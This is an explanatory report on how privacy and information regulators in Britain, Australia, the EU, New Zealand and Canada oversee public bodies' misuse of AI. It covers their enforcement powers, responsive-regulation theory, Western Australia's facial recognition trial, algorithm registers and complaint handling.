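# How well information regulators oversee the misuse of AI by government

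## Information regulators, their powers, and misuse of AI in government

An information regulator is an independent public body that enforces privacy law, freedom-of-information law, or both. Privacy law, which Europeans call data protection law, limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people ("personal data"). Freedom-of-information law gives the public a right to see records that government holds. Britain's regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In Australia, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) covers the federal government, and the state of Victoria has its own regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC). Every member state of the European Union has at least one data protection authority. Independence mainly means freedom from ministers' control. Victoria's *Privacy and Data Protection Act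 2014* prevents ministers from directing the Commissioner's work except where the Act expressly allows it.

On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission replaced the ICO as Britain's data protection regulator under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Previously, the law vested all of the office's powers in one person, the Information Commissioner. A board now holds those powers and decides collectively. The sponsoring ministry, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, said in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the regulator's role and powers were unchanged. Most British cases discussed below predate the change, so "ICO" means the regulator under either name.

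Many of these offices oversee both privacy and freedom of information because the two laws can apply to the same documents. When a citizen requests a government file that names other people, a single office can weigh openness against privacy without waiting for another body to rule. Australia has largely combined the roles at the federal level, where the Freedom of Information Commissioner can exercise the same privacy powers as the Information Commissioner and the Privacy Commissioner, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Regulatory Action Policy*. Canada and New Zealand keep the roles separate. Canada has an Information Commissioner for access to records and a Privacy Commissioner for personal data, while in New Zealand the Ombudsman handles complaints about access to official information. Administrative convenience is not the only reason for mergers. Victoria created OVIC in 2017 by abolishing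 its separate privacy and freedom-of-information commissioners, which ended what iTnews' *Victoria dismantles privacy commission* called a "long and bitter spat" between the government and the privacy commissioner, David Watts.

It is useful for one regulator to oversee both freedom of information and privacy. Freedom-of-information requests are one way for outsiders to learn that a government AI system exists, and privacy law limits what an agency may do with it. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) has investigated VicForests, the state's logging company, under both laws. OVIC's *Regulatory action* page lists one case about unlawful surveillance of members of the public and another about the company's handling of a series of requests for documents.

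Information regulators oversee government AI through privacy law, although no legislature set them up for that purpose. Privacy law applies to personal data whatever the technology, and most of the AI that governments use on people relies on personal data. A model that picks benefit claims for fraud checks needs the claimants' records, and a police camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist processes images of their faces. The law also covers most of the state. OVIC's remit, for instance, includes departments, councils, Victoria Police and the administrative side of the courts. A regulator can therefore open a case about an AI system without an AI statute, provided that the system handles information about people, which a model that forecasts river levels does not.

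A few rules target automation directly. British and EU law require an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, before an organisation starts using their data in a risky way. Some provisions cover automated decisions, which a computer system makes about a person wholly or largely by itself, using simple rules or machine learning. Wotton Kearney's *Australian Privacy Act Reforms* (2026) notes that Australia's 2024 reforms introduced transparency requirements for automated decisions that significantly affect people. These requirements start on 10 December 2026. In Britain, the ICO's *One year on* (2026) reported that the regulator was starting work on a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.

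### Four kinds of misuse

A public body misuses AI when its use of an AI or automated system breaks the law or the body's own rules, or wrongly harms people. Misuse can be unintentional. Cases fall into four kinds, though one system can belong to several.

Government staff sometimes put personal data into public chatbots. A child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT while drafting a report for a protection application, and the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) investigated after the worker's department reported the incident.

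Public bodies sometimes deploy AI systems without a legal basis. Privacy law generally requires them to have a lawful ground before handling personal data, and the requirements are stricter for faces and fingerprints. Police officers in several countries ran photographs through Clearview AI, a private search engine for faces copied from the web, and regulators ruled against them.

Automated decisions can also be wrong or discriminatory. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year and demanded repayment of debts that many of them did not owe.

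A government body might also reuse data for a new purpose. Public Transport Victoria collected travel records from myki fare cards to run its ticketing system, then gave them to the organisers of a data-science competition. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) investigated and issued a compliance notice.

The kinds of misuse differ in how they are discovered and in what a regulator can do about them. A chatbot upload takes seconds and leaves its trace on the employee's screen, so the regulator relies heavily on the employer to report it. A system without a legal basis may run for years, and an order to stop it would do some good even then. People who receive a wrong decision do notice, but they are likely to complain about the money, and to the benefits office or a tribunal. Reuse of records is the hardest for the people concerned to see, since nothing happens to them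 when their records move.

### The tools, from mildest to most severe

Regulators often picture their tools as a ladder or pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom and sanctions at the top. The mildest tool is guidance, which is advice on what the law requires, either public or tailored to one body. Warnings are also near the bottom. According to the ICO's draft *Data protection enforcement procedural guidance* (2025), the ICO uses a warning to tell a body that its planned use of data would probably break the law. The body may go ahead anyway, but the ICO may then count this against it when choosing a sanction.

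An audit is a planned examination of how a body handles personal data. It needs no suspicion of a breach and usually ends in recommendations. In Victoria, audits may include requests for policies and impact assessments, site visits, interviews with key staff and a review of databases, according to OVIC's *Regulatory Action Policy 2022-25* (2022). Many British audits proceed by consent. If a body does not consent, the regulator can serve an "assessment notice" under section 146 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. The notice allows it to enter premises, inspect documents and equipment, watch the processing as it happens, and ask to interview staff who are willing.

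An investigation is an inquiry into a suspected breach, and it can end in a formal finding. The suspicion may come from a complaint, a newspaper, a whistleblower, another regulator or the body's own report of a data breach. Regulators turn most leads down. The ICO receives many thousands of complaints a year and acknowledges in its draft guidance that it cannot investigate them all. In choosing cases, OVIC considers the number of people affected, their vulnerability and the demands on its limited staff. During an investigation, OVIC can compel a person to produce documents or give evidence on oath. The ICO gained a comparable power over witnesses in February 2026. A person who ignores an "interview notice" from the ICO risks a fine, and one who knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement in reply commits an offence. The ICO cannot use this power when investigating the intelligence services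 or other bodies that deal with security matters, whose work is the hardest for outsiders to see.

A reprimand is a formal and usually public statement that a body broke the law. It carries no penalty and does not require the body to do anything. It often comes with recommendations, which are voluntary. The ICO uses reprimands mainly for less serious breaches. The large exception is public bodies, which it also reprimands where its policy towards the public sector rules out a fine. OVIC's nearest equivalent is a published investigation report.

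A compliance notice is a binding order to do something or to stop doing it. Britain calls it an enforcement notice, and EU law calls it a corrective order. The thresholds for issuing one differ widely. Under section 149 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, any failure to comply with the main data protection duties, including those of the police, is enough, though the order may demand only what the regulator considers appropriate to remedy the failure. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) must find a breach that is serious or flagrant, or similar breaches on at least five occasions in two years. It usually serves a notice only when the body has not fixed the problem during the investigation, so a count of OVIC's notices understates how often it finds breaches.

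The next power is the fine, and above it is the ban, an order to stop a particular use of personal data. In most statutes a ban is the strongest form of binding order. A British enforcement notice, for example, can require a body to stop processing data temporarily or permanently. A ban ranks above a fine because it takes away the data a system depends on, while a department can pay a fine and keep the system running.

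### Powers over public bodies, country by country

Three formal powers separate a regulator that can force a government to act from one that can only advise: compelling audits, issuing binding orders, and fining public bodies. In the EU, these powers depend on who is handling the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most of government, while a separate law, Directive 2016/680, covers police and prosecutors and leaves much of the detail to each country's parliament. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and put its police rules into the Data Protection Act 2018.

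| Jurisdiction | Compel an audit? | Issue a binding order? | Fine a public body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, including police | Yes, by assessment notice | Yes, by enforcement notice, including an order to stop | Yes, up to £17.5 million, with exceptions for Parliament, the Crown Estate and the Royal Household |
| EU, GDPR | Yes (Article 58) | Yes, including a ban (Article 58) | Each member state decides (Article 83) |
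| EU, police rules | National law must give the regulator access to the data and information it needs (Article 47) | Yes, in the form that national law lays down (Article 47) | National law decides |
| Victoria | OVIC can audit on its own initiative; its power to compel evidence belongs to investigations | Yes, for serious, flagrant or repeated breaches | No; OVIC can prosecute a body that ignores a notice, but not the Crown |
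| Australia, federal | Yes, by an "assessment" | Yes, by a determination after an investigation | Only through a court, which can impose a civil penalty |
| New Zealand | No general audit power; the Commissioner can open an inquiry and demand information | Yes, by compliance notice, which a tribunal can enforce | No; defying the tribunal is an offence with a fine of up to NZ$10,000 |
| Canada, federal | Yes, the Commissioner can review a department's compliance and summon evidence | No, recommendations only | No |

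The powers of Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) over government have some limits. A public body normally does not have to comply with an assessment notice until the time for an appeal has run out, and an appeal delays compliance further. The ICO can shorten the wait to seven days by explaining why the matter is urgent, or to less than that if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The *Data Protection Act 2018* sets the same maximum fine for a police force as for a ministry, but the ICO may rarely come near it, because its *Public sector approach* (2025) reserves fines on public authorities for "the most egregious cases".

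In Victoria, a public body that ignores a compliance notice commits an offence and faces a fine of up to 3,000 penalty units, roughly A$600,000 at recent values. But section 8 of the 2014 Act, at least in its 2020 version, exempts the Crown, which includes government departments, from prosecution for any offence under the Act. The fine therefore appears to be a real threat to a council, which has its own legal identity, but little threat to the departments that run child protection or public housing. For those departments, the remaining checks are publicity and a review by the state tribunal, which the department itself has to request.

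Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner has the least power of the group once an investigation ends. The office can summon witnesses and documents much as its counterparts do, but a department can then decline to follow its advice. Some provinces, including British Columbia and Quebec, give their own regulators the power to make orders.

Several of these laws are changing. Most of Britain's new enforcement powers took effect on 5 February 2026. Besides compelling interviews, the regulator can now use an assessment notice to require a body to commission and pay for a report from an approved outside expert, on terms the regulator sets. This may matter a good deal for AI, because an office with few machine-learning specialists could use it to get a system properly tested. In June 2026 the ICO had yet to publish final guidance on the new powers, but it said it would use them in the meantime for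 the most serious cases.

Australia's federal government published a draft privacy bill on 31 August 2026 and plans to introduce legislation before the end of the year. Allens' *A new era for privacy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it the most significant overhaul of the country's privacy framework since 2014. Seven of the roughly 40 proposals in the Attorney-General's Department's *Consultation paper* (2026) aim to make the OAIC more efficient. New Zealand has changed agencies' duties more than its Commissioner's powers. Since May 2026, an agency must, with some exceptions, tell people when it collects their information from someone else.

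The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal could instead weaken oversight by changing the definition of personal data, on which every power in the GDPR row of the table depends. Harbottle & Lewis' *Data protection update* (2026) reports that the EU's two data protection bodies strongly opposed the change in February 2026, warning that it could narrow the definition. If a government's training data or risk scores no longer counted as personal, the regulator could not use its powers to audit, issue orders or impose bans over them.

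## A test of effectiveness: the enforcement pyramid applied to government

Powers to audit, order and fine matter only if they change how public bodies behave. The most influential account of how a regulator achieves this is responsive regulation, a theory that the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite developed for business in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In a long-running dispute, most academics thought that companies obeyed the law only under threat, while most regulators thought that persuasion worked. Ayres and Braithwaite considered both views partly right, because the same company, and even the same manager, may care mainly about money in one dealing with a regulator and about doing the right thing in the next. They therefore asked when regulators should punish and when they should persuade.

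### How the pyramid works

Their answer was the enforcement pyramid. In one version, which might suit factories or nursing homes, the regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the licence to operate, and finally revokes it. The width of each layer represents its share of enforcement work, so nearly all of that work should happen near the base. The regulator moves up the pyramid when a company refuses to comply and back down when it reforms.

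Starting with persuasion, at the base of the pyramid, saves money. A mines inspectorate that prosecutes by habit will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment also insults people who were already trying to comply, and some of them stop trying. Others learn to exploit loopholes, and the regulator responds with ever more detailed rules that don't address the underlying problem. Ayres and Braithwaite think persuasion matters most where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as AI plainly does. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite often saw managers take an inspector aside to point out hazards that head office had declined to pay to fix, during his fieldwork in coal mines and nursing homes.

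The rule for moving up and down the pyramid comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. A company cheats by evading the rules while the regulator is lenient, and a regulator can cheat by treating a compliant company harshly. Players who expect to meet repeatedly often do best with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first, punishing the other side when it cheats, and forgiving it when it stops. The strategy fails in one-off encounters, because a cheat who will never meet the regulator again has no later punishment to fear. In this respect, government seems well suited to tit-for-tat, since an information regulator deals with the same departments and police forces for decades.

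Persuasion at the base still needs a threat behind it. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his work at the American price-control office in the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The remaining 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. A severe penalty alone does not make a threat credible, because a regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, and the station knows that. Braithwaite adds in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that a pyramid with a low peak puts less pressure on firms to settle matters at the base. A regulator therefore needs sanctions it can use in the middle of the pyramid as well as a severe one at the top.

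There was little evidence for that last claim when they made it. A study of 96 Australian regulators had identified a group, including the central bank, that held enormous powers and almost never used them, but Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not establish whether those regulators got better results. Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors kept their authority even though the fines were very small. They bluffed by emphasizing how humiliating a court appearance would be. Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether such a bluff could last long in a more litigious country. A government department with its own lawyers would probably be hard to bluff too.

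### The deterrence condition

A short formula captures the threat. A body that weighs only costs and benefits complies when

p × (F + R) > G

where p is the chance that the regulator catches the breach and penalises it, F is the fine, R is the cost of a damaged reputation, and G is what the body gains by breaking the rule. Reputation belongs in the formula even when no sales are at stake. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large companies that had been through public scandals, and found that they cared deeply about their good name whether or not profits had suffered.

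All the figures below are invented. A company and a public body are each deciding whether to start using an AI system without the impact assessment and testing that the law requires. Skipping them would save £200,000.

| | Company | Public body |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the rule (G) | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Chance of being caught and penalised (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Fine imposed | £1.5 million | £1.5 million |
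| Part of the fine that decision-makers feel (F) | £1.5 million | £300,000 |
| Reputational loss (R) | £1 million | £500,000 |
| Expected penalty, p × (F + R) | £250,000 | £80,000 |
| Outcome | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| Value of p needed for compliance | Above 8% | Above 25% |

The company's owners bear the cost of its fine, and its managers answer to them. The public body has no shareholders and pays with taxpayers' money, and the finance ministry may make up the shortfall. If it does not, the cost falls on people who use the body's services, who may be the same people whose data it misused. The ICO gave similar reasons for its trial of fewer fines on public bodies. I have also assumed that the public body loses less from damage to its reputation, because benefit claimants cannot take their claims to a competitor.

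That assumption is disputable, since ministers and police chiefs also fear bad headlines. But even if the public body faced the same £1 million loss as the company, its expected penalty would rise only to £130,000, less than the £200,000 it saves.

To deter the public body with fines alone, the regulator would have to charge it more than £7.5 million, five times the original amount, and most of that would come out of its spending on services. The regulator could instead raise the chance of detection from 10 per cent to just over 25 per cent. If it imposed no fines and relied on reputational damage, it would need to catch more than 40 per cent of breaches. A regulator that imposes small fines or none therefore has to be much better at finding misuse, or make its findings more damaging to the public body.

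The formula fits deliberate choices best. The Victorian child protection worker who used ChatGPT was probably not weighing a fine against the time saved. In such cases managers make the calculation, when they decide whether training staff or blocking a website is worth the money. Delay also affects the calculation. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on work by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin, who showed that a company often gains by stalling, because negotiation postpones the cost of complying and may reduce it. Stalling stops being worthwhile only if the penalty grows with the delay.

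### Why the top is weak against the state

The upper layers of the pyramid work by threatening a company's existence. A police force has no licence to lose, and no government would close a force for misusing data. The nearest equivalent is a ban on one use of data, which lets the public body keep operating. A ban can still have a strong effect when the tool is separate from the rest of the body's work, as a face-search subscription is. It is much harder to impose on a system that pays people's benefits every week.

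Wilson and Rachal (1977), in *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, argued that one public agency has a harder time controlling another than controlling a private firm. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, sets out their four reasons. One is that regulators have less financial leverage over public bodies. The federal government could threaten private hospitals with the loss of Medicare and Medicaid payments, but the Veterans Administration's hospitals had their own appropriation. Another is that public bodies have competing goals. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer whose mission was to supply cheap power to poor Americans, polluted more than most private utilities. The Boston Housing Authority explained its breaches of the housing code by the need to keep rents low. Regulators of government AI should expect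 police forces to defend themselves in the same way by citing the need to catch criminals, and welfare departments by citing the need to stop fraud.

The remaining reasons are about authority. The government can cancel a private firm's contract or sue it, but a regulator does not control another agency's budget, staff or structure. Agencies are also independent of one another, and each can look for allies elsewhere in government. Wilson and Rachal added that American courts could not settle disputes between agencies without breaching the separation of powers. In later litigation between the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Environmental Protection Agency, the US Department of Justice raised the question of whether two agencies whose heads the president can dismiss could have a genuine legal dispute.

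Information regulators avoid part of this problem. Ministers cannot normally direct them, and in Britain and Victoria a public body can challenge the regulator's order before a tribunal, so a dispute between two arms of the state can end in a binding ruling. But a ministry that dislikes a ruling can still complain to the ministers who fund the regulator, or propose a law that makes the practice legal. Companies can lobby too, but they have no seat in cabinet. The government can also reorganise the regulator, as Victoria did after its quarrel with its privacy commissioner.

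Koppell doubted that the contrast was as sharp as Wilson and Rachal made it. He argued that cutting off a private hospital's funds is a blunt and politically unlikely step, and that regulators of private firms also have to balance competing goals. His main objection was that Wilson and Rachal had not compared public bodies with private firms. Koppell coded 16 published case studies, half about public bodies and half about private ones. Regulators relied on penalties in three-quarters of the cases in each group. Relations were cooperative in half of the public cases and a quarter of the private ones, and courts were active in the same proportions, the reverse of what Wilson and Rachal's argument would suggest. Sixteen cases cannot settle much, and he measured the style of regulation, not whether it worked. Cooperation might mean that public bodies listen, or that their regulators are too lenient.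 Larger American data favour Wilson and Rachal. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that public bodies broke two environmental laws more often than firms did and were less likely to face penalties.

Persuasion can still work when the sanctions at the top of the pyramid are weak. Many officials want to obey the law because it is the law, and a finding of illegality can help them win an argument inside their organisation. A nursing home administrator told Braithwaite's team that without inspectors "we'd have no power with the proprietor". A data protection officer who wants to stop a risky project may be in a similar position.

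### The critics, and the replies

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, of the London School of Economics, studied enforcement at Britain's environment department in 2005 and concluded that the pyramid leaves out much of a regulator's work. Their 2007 paper *Really Responsive Regulation*, published in revised form in the *Modern Law Review* in 2008, begins with the problems of escalating step by step. A regulator cannot safely escalate gradually where one failure could be catastrophic. Returning to persuasion is also hard, because a prosecution may destroy the trust that persuasion needs. Gradual escalation has little effect on firms that respond far more to their competitors or their industry's habits than to the regulator. Where several regulators cover the same activity, firms may not know which one to follow.

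In practice, regulators often never move up the pyramid. They may lack the middle sanctions, the evidence or the political support, or fear the consequences. Baldwin and Black also report a fairness objection by the legal scholar Karen Yeung. If the regulator's response depends on cooperation, a polite body that caused widespread harm is treated leniently, while a stubborn body is punished heavily for a minor breach. This is a real danger with government departments, which are usually polite.

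For AI oversight, Baldwin and Black's most damaging criticism is that the pyramid guides a regulator's response only to breaches it already knows about. Their main example is sea fishing, where inspectors could check only a small share of boats and landings and relied heavily on fishermen's own reports of their catches. Britain's National Audit Office found it impossible to determine how many breaches went undetected. Regulators of government AI face a similar problem when they depend on departments to declare their own systems and report their own incidents. Sanctions can make this worse. When the environment department prosecuted farmers under vague rules about cultivating wild land, it lost the cooperation of the farmers' union, and its advisory work suffered.

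Braithwaite has answered several of these points by changing the theory. He still starts with negotiation, but Baldwin and Black recount that the next step now depends on why a firm broke the rules. Willing firms get more dialogue, calculating firms get deterrence, and incompetent or irrational firms lose the ability to do harm, for example by losing their licence. For a weak regulator facing a strong opponent, Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* page proposes a "pyramid of networked escalation", in which a regulator that runs out of sanctions brings in other organisations to add pressure. This idea transfers well to government. An information regulator that cannot deter a ministry can still supply evidence to a parliamentary committee, an auditor, a newspaper or the lawyers for the people affected. But Baldwin and Black warn that networks can end in deadlock or let one interest dominate.

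Braithwaite has also retreated from the claim that severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid always help. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), he cites research that peaceful resistance to regimes succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and concludes that the "big gun" idea fails as a general theory. Fines are very different from armed struggle, so this is weak evidence on whether an information regulator would do better with larger ones. The recent studies he lists in support of responsive regulation do not help much either. Those whose titles name a subject deal with corporate crime and company disclosure, and their results may not carry over to ministries.

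### Five questions to ask of a real case

The number of fines a regulator issues is a poor measure of its effectiveness. Few fines could mean that public bodies obey the law, that the regulator misses their breaches, or that it finds breaches and takes no action. On Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, the best regulator might issue hardly any. The number of complaints is no better, because it rises when a regulator improves its website or a scandal reaches the news, and people cannot complain about a system they have never heard of. Baldwin and Black observe that regulators commonly measure their own activity because the figures are cheap and quick to collect, but few measure whether behaviour has changed.

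They divide enforcement into five tasks: detecting breaches, developing tools, applying them, assessing the results and modifying the approach. Five questions adapted from this list are suited to studying individual cases.

The regulator's published decision normally records how the misuse came to light, whether through a complaint, a journalist, a report by the government body itself or an audit. Over a series of cases, these sources indicate whether the regulator finds problems itself or waits for others to bring them. They don't show how much misuse went undetected, so it helps to check the cases against contracts and documents released under freedom-of-information law.

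Regulators usually measure how long a decision took from the day they opened the case. For the people affected, the relevant period began when the system went into use, a date that may appear in a contract, a press release or an impact assessment. It is also useful to record when any appeal ended and whether the system kept running in the meantime.

One can assess whether the law addressed the harm by comparing the legal breaches in the decision with what people suffered, as described in court judgments, public inquiries and ombudsman reports. For example, if a welfare agency demands money that people do not owe, and the regulator rules only that the agency stored their records insecurely, the ruling may be correct but leave the demand in place.

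One test of a regulator's effectiveness is whether the public body changed its behaviour. The body's own announcement that it has accepted the recommendations is the weakest evidence. A follow-up audit, a cancelled contract, or usage logs showing that staff have stopped using the system are better. The order of events also matters. If the body abandoned the system for its own reasons before the regulator ruled, the ruling deserves little credit.

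Finding out whether the change lasted and spread means returning a year or two later to look for repeat findings against the same body and for similar systems elsewhere. If one police force stops using a tool and its neighbours carry on, the regulator has solved one case but not the wider problem. Public records are poorest on this point, since few regulators go back to check and hardly any publish what other bodies did after reading a decision.

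## Finding out what AI public bodies use

No information regulator has a full list of the AI systems that government runs. Regulators learn about them from the public bodies themselves, from people who complain and from outsiders who look for them, but each of these sources misses some systems.

### Impact assessments and prior consultation

In principle, the regulator learns about a risky system before a public body uses it. If the impact assessment of a British or EU public body finds a high risk that the body cannot reduce, the body must consult the regulator before using the system. Under the GDPR, the regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more if the project is complex.

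Prior consultation misses bodies that are confident in their safeguards, because each body assesses its own project. It rates the risk, lists its safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. If it decides they are, it has no duty to consult anyone and can file the assessment away. The regulator can demand the document, but only if it knows the project exists.

Assessments also miss tools that public bodies adopt without starting a new project. A council that switches on an AI assistant inside software it already licenses may not notice that it is doing anything new. In June 2026, *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (Lepper, 2026) reported that the ICO had promised ministers a guide to the data protection checks that public bodies should make when they buy off-the-shelf AI. Better advice may improve the assessments that bodies write, but it does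 little when a body never begins one.

When a regulator learns of an AI system too late, the failure usually shows in the gap between the date the public body started using it and the date it told the regulator. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, put body-worn cameras with facial recognition on 50 officers, and sent Alberta's privacy commissioner their impact assessment in the week the pilot went live. The commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected that the force needed her approval first, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The force replied that it did not need approval at the trial stage. That argument is convenient for the police because it lets them scan real people without approval, and by the time the trial ends the force has bought the equipment, trained the officers and collected a list of arrests to show the government.

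### Western Australia's facial recognition trial

The Western Australia Police Force began a trial of live facial recognition on 22 June 2026. Cameras on or near a marked van scanned passers-by and compared their faces with a list of about 4,000 people. When the system found a likely match, officers checked it and decided whether to approach the person. While the police commissioner, Col Blanch, was holding a press conference about the trial, the cameras picked out a woman in the crowd who had failed to appear in court.

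WA Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), finished six weeks before the launch, rated every privacy risk as low once safeguards were in place. It rated AI risks separately, and the highest, transparency, was still moderate after safeguards. The police attributed that risk to poor public awareness and limited engagement with stakeholders and the community. For WA Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026), they had consulted only their own divisions, such as legal services and cultural engagement. They promised to involve councils, community groups and businesses before and during the trial.

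They did not ask the privacy regulator. The state's Office of the Information Commissioner, OIC WA (2026), issued a statement on 9 July, after journalists contacted it about the trial. It said that it knew of the trial, but that the police had not invited it to take part in any formal consultation and that it had had no input into the design. It welcomed the work the police had done on privacy, then listed what worried it:

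- The system collects sensitive information about everyone it scans, even if it deletes the data within moments, and legal duties attach to that collection.
- An assessment that looks only at individuals overlooks "collective privacy harms", because people who feel watched change how they behave and speak.
- A trial can grow. More frequent deployments, covert cameras or a link to existing CCTV would each add significantly to the risk.
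- False matches can lead officers to stop the wrong people, and some populations face higher error rates than others.

Blanch defended the trial as less intrusive than ordinary CCTV because the van was clearly marked and the system pixelated, and did not store, the faces of people who were not on the list, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. Dali Kaafar, a cybersecurity professor at Macquarie University, called the comparison misleading because ordinary cameras do not try to identify everyone in view. Kaafar's argument is stronger. Deleting a face quickly limits what can go wrong later, but the system still has to measure the face and search for it. Blanch also did not explain in this defence why the police left the regulator out.

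The police had little legal reason to involve the regulator. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a digital rights group, noted that the state's new privacy principles would take effect only on 1 July, nine days after the trial began. Those principles, in the *Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act 2024*, require an impact assessment for projects with significant privacy risks. They also require a body that automates all or part of a decision to assess the risks of bias and discrimination. The regulator said it was requesting information to inform any future projects, and did not accuse the police of breaking the law.

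*Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA* (Burt, 2026) reported in August that Aboriginal advocates had joined the regulator in calling the consultation rushed and inadequate. On their privacy form, the police had answered "No" to a question about whether the activity would especially affect Aboriginal people. The form comes from a template for information-sharing agreements, and a "yes" would have triggered a further assessment only for such an agreement. But the answer seems inconsistent with the equality assessment, where the police accepted that some groups might be over-represented on the list and promised to consult Aboriginal communities.

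The trial ended as planned on 31 October. WA Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page reports 100 deployments, 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 122 arrests. Officers also spoke to 146 registered sex offenders whom the system had flagged, so a good part of its use seems to have been keeping track of known offenders. The police counted nine incorrect alerts and put the error rate at 0.00065 per cent of all faces scanned. About 3 per cent of the alerts, or one in 32, were wrong, and this is the figure that matters to someone an officer has just stopped. The totals do not break the errors down by ethnicity, and nine errors would be too few to show whether error rates differ between ethnic groups.

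The trial was never secret, and the police published far more than most forces do, but the regulator lost the chance to influence the trial while it was still easy to change. An early conversation might have led to an independent evaluation, for instance, whereas the police are now evaluating the trial themselves.

### Public registers and privacy policies

A public register lists every public body's AI systems in one place for anyone to read, which avoids the problem of who tells whom. Britain uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which a public body describes a tool, its purpose, its data, its supplier and the part that people play in the decision. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but police forces and councils can choose whether to use it. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or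 that deal with the public directly, and it exempts some sensitive uses. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the register held only 33 records by January 2025.

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022 and let most bodies decide what to put in it. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the state's independent auditor, tested how complete the register was by asking 70 central government organisations what AI they used. They reported 433 systems, of which only about 5 per cent were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems, so a regulator relying on impact assessments would also have missed many of them.

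The Dutch exercise is the best model for testing a register, because people can find the gaps in a register only by comparing it with another source, such as a survey, a list of contracts or the replies to freedom-of-information requests. The entries are likely to come from bodies that keep good records, and to cover tools those bodies are happy to talk about. A regulator can still use them to learn what a supplier sells and then ask other bodies whether they have bought it.

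From 10 December 2026, Australia will require federal agencies and companies covered by the *Privacy Act* to disclose in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions. The duty applies when a decision could significantly affect a person's rights or interests and a program uses that person's information. The policy must state what kinds of personal information the programs use, which kinds of decision they make alone, and which kinds a person makes after a program has done something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. The last category matters because public bodies often argue that a system does not decide anything if a person makes the final decision.

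The duty requires agencies to list kinds of decision in their policies, but not to name the system or its supplier, or to disclose how often the system is wrong. State police forces and councils fall outside the federal act, so the duty would not have applied to the Western Australian trial. The duty may help the OAIC mainly by giving it a written statement to check. If an agency's policy mentions no automated decisions and an assessment then finds some, the agency has broken the law and the breach is easy to prove.

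### Complaints

Members of the public contact regulators far more often than public bodies do, and the ICO has struggled to pick out the serious cases. ICO (2025) admitted in a consultation paper that it generally took complaints in the order they arrived. It had no dedicated triage team and no consistent criteria for identifying urgent complaints. Staff flagged some informally, but a complaint about a problem affecting many people could still wait in the queue.

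The ICO replaced this approach in February 2026. Under its *Data protection framework*, staff assess each complaint against published criteria to decide how far to take it. They record some "for information purposes only", without investigating, and the office uses the records to spot trends and emerging risks. MLex's *Data complaints affecting children, large groups prioritized in new UK framework* (2026) reported an update in July. The ICO now prioritises complaints that involve serious harm, large numbers of people, or people who need extra support, such as children. It also reviews any organisation that attracts 12 complaints in a month, though reaching that number does not automatically lead to action.

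By then the framework faced a legal threat. In June, the campaigning organisations Good Law Project and Open Rights Group accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints. Lawyers for Jim Killock, who runs the Open Rights Group, sent the regulator Good Law Project's *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026), the formal letter that comes before a court challenge to a public body's decision. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics called the new system a "digital bin" for the public's concerns. Good Law Project's *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) compared nearly 40,000 complaints in a year with two fines.

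That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because many complaints concern small matters, such as a late reply to someone who asked for their own records, and nobody would expect most of them to lead to a fine. The legal question is narrower. The statute requires the ICO to investigate a complaint "to the extent appropriate" and to tell the complainant the outcome. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held, in a case brought by the businessman Ben Delo, that the Commissioner need not reach a firm conclusion on every complaint. The campaigners will probably have to show that logging a complaint and doing nothing more does not count as investigating it.

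In the foreword to its consultation response, the ICO said that complaints were at a record high, its old model was "stretched to its limit" and it had no extra resources to meet the demand. These are fair reasons for sorting complaints, and sorting them by harm is better than sorting them by date, but it may not help the regulator find AI systems.

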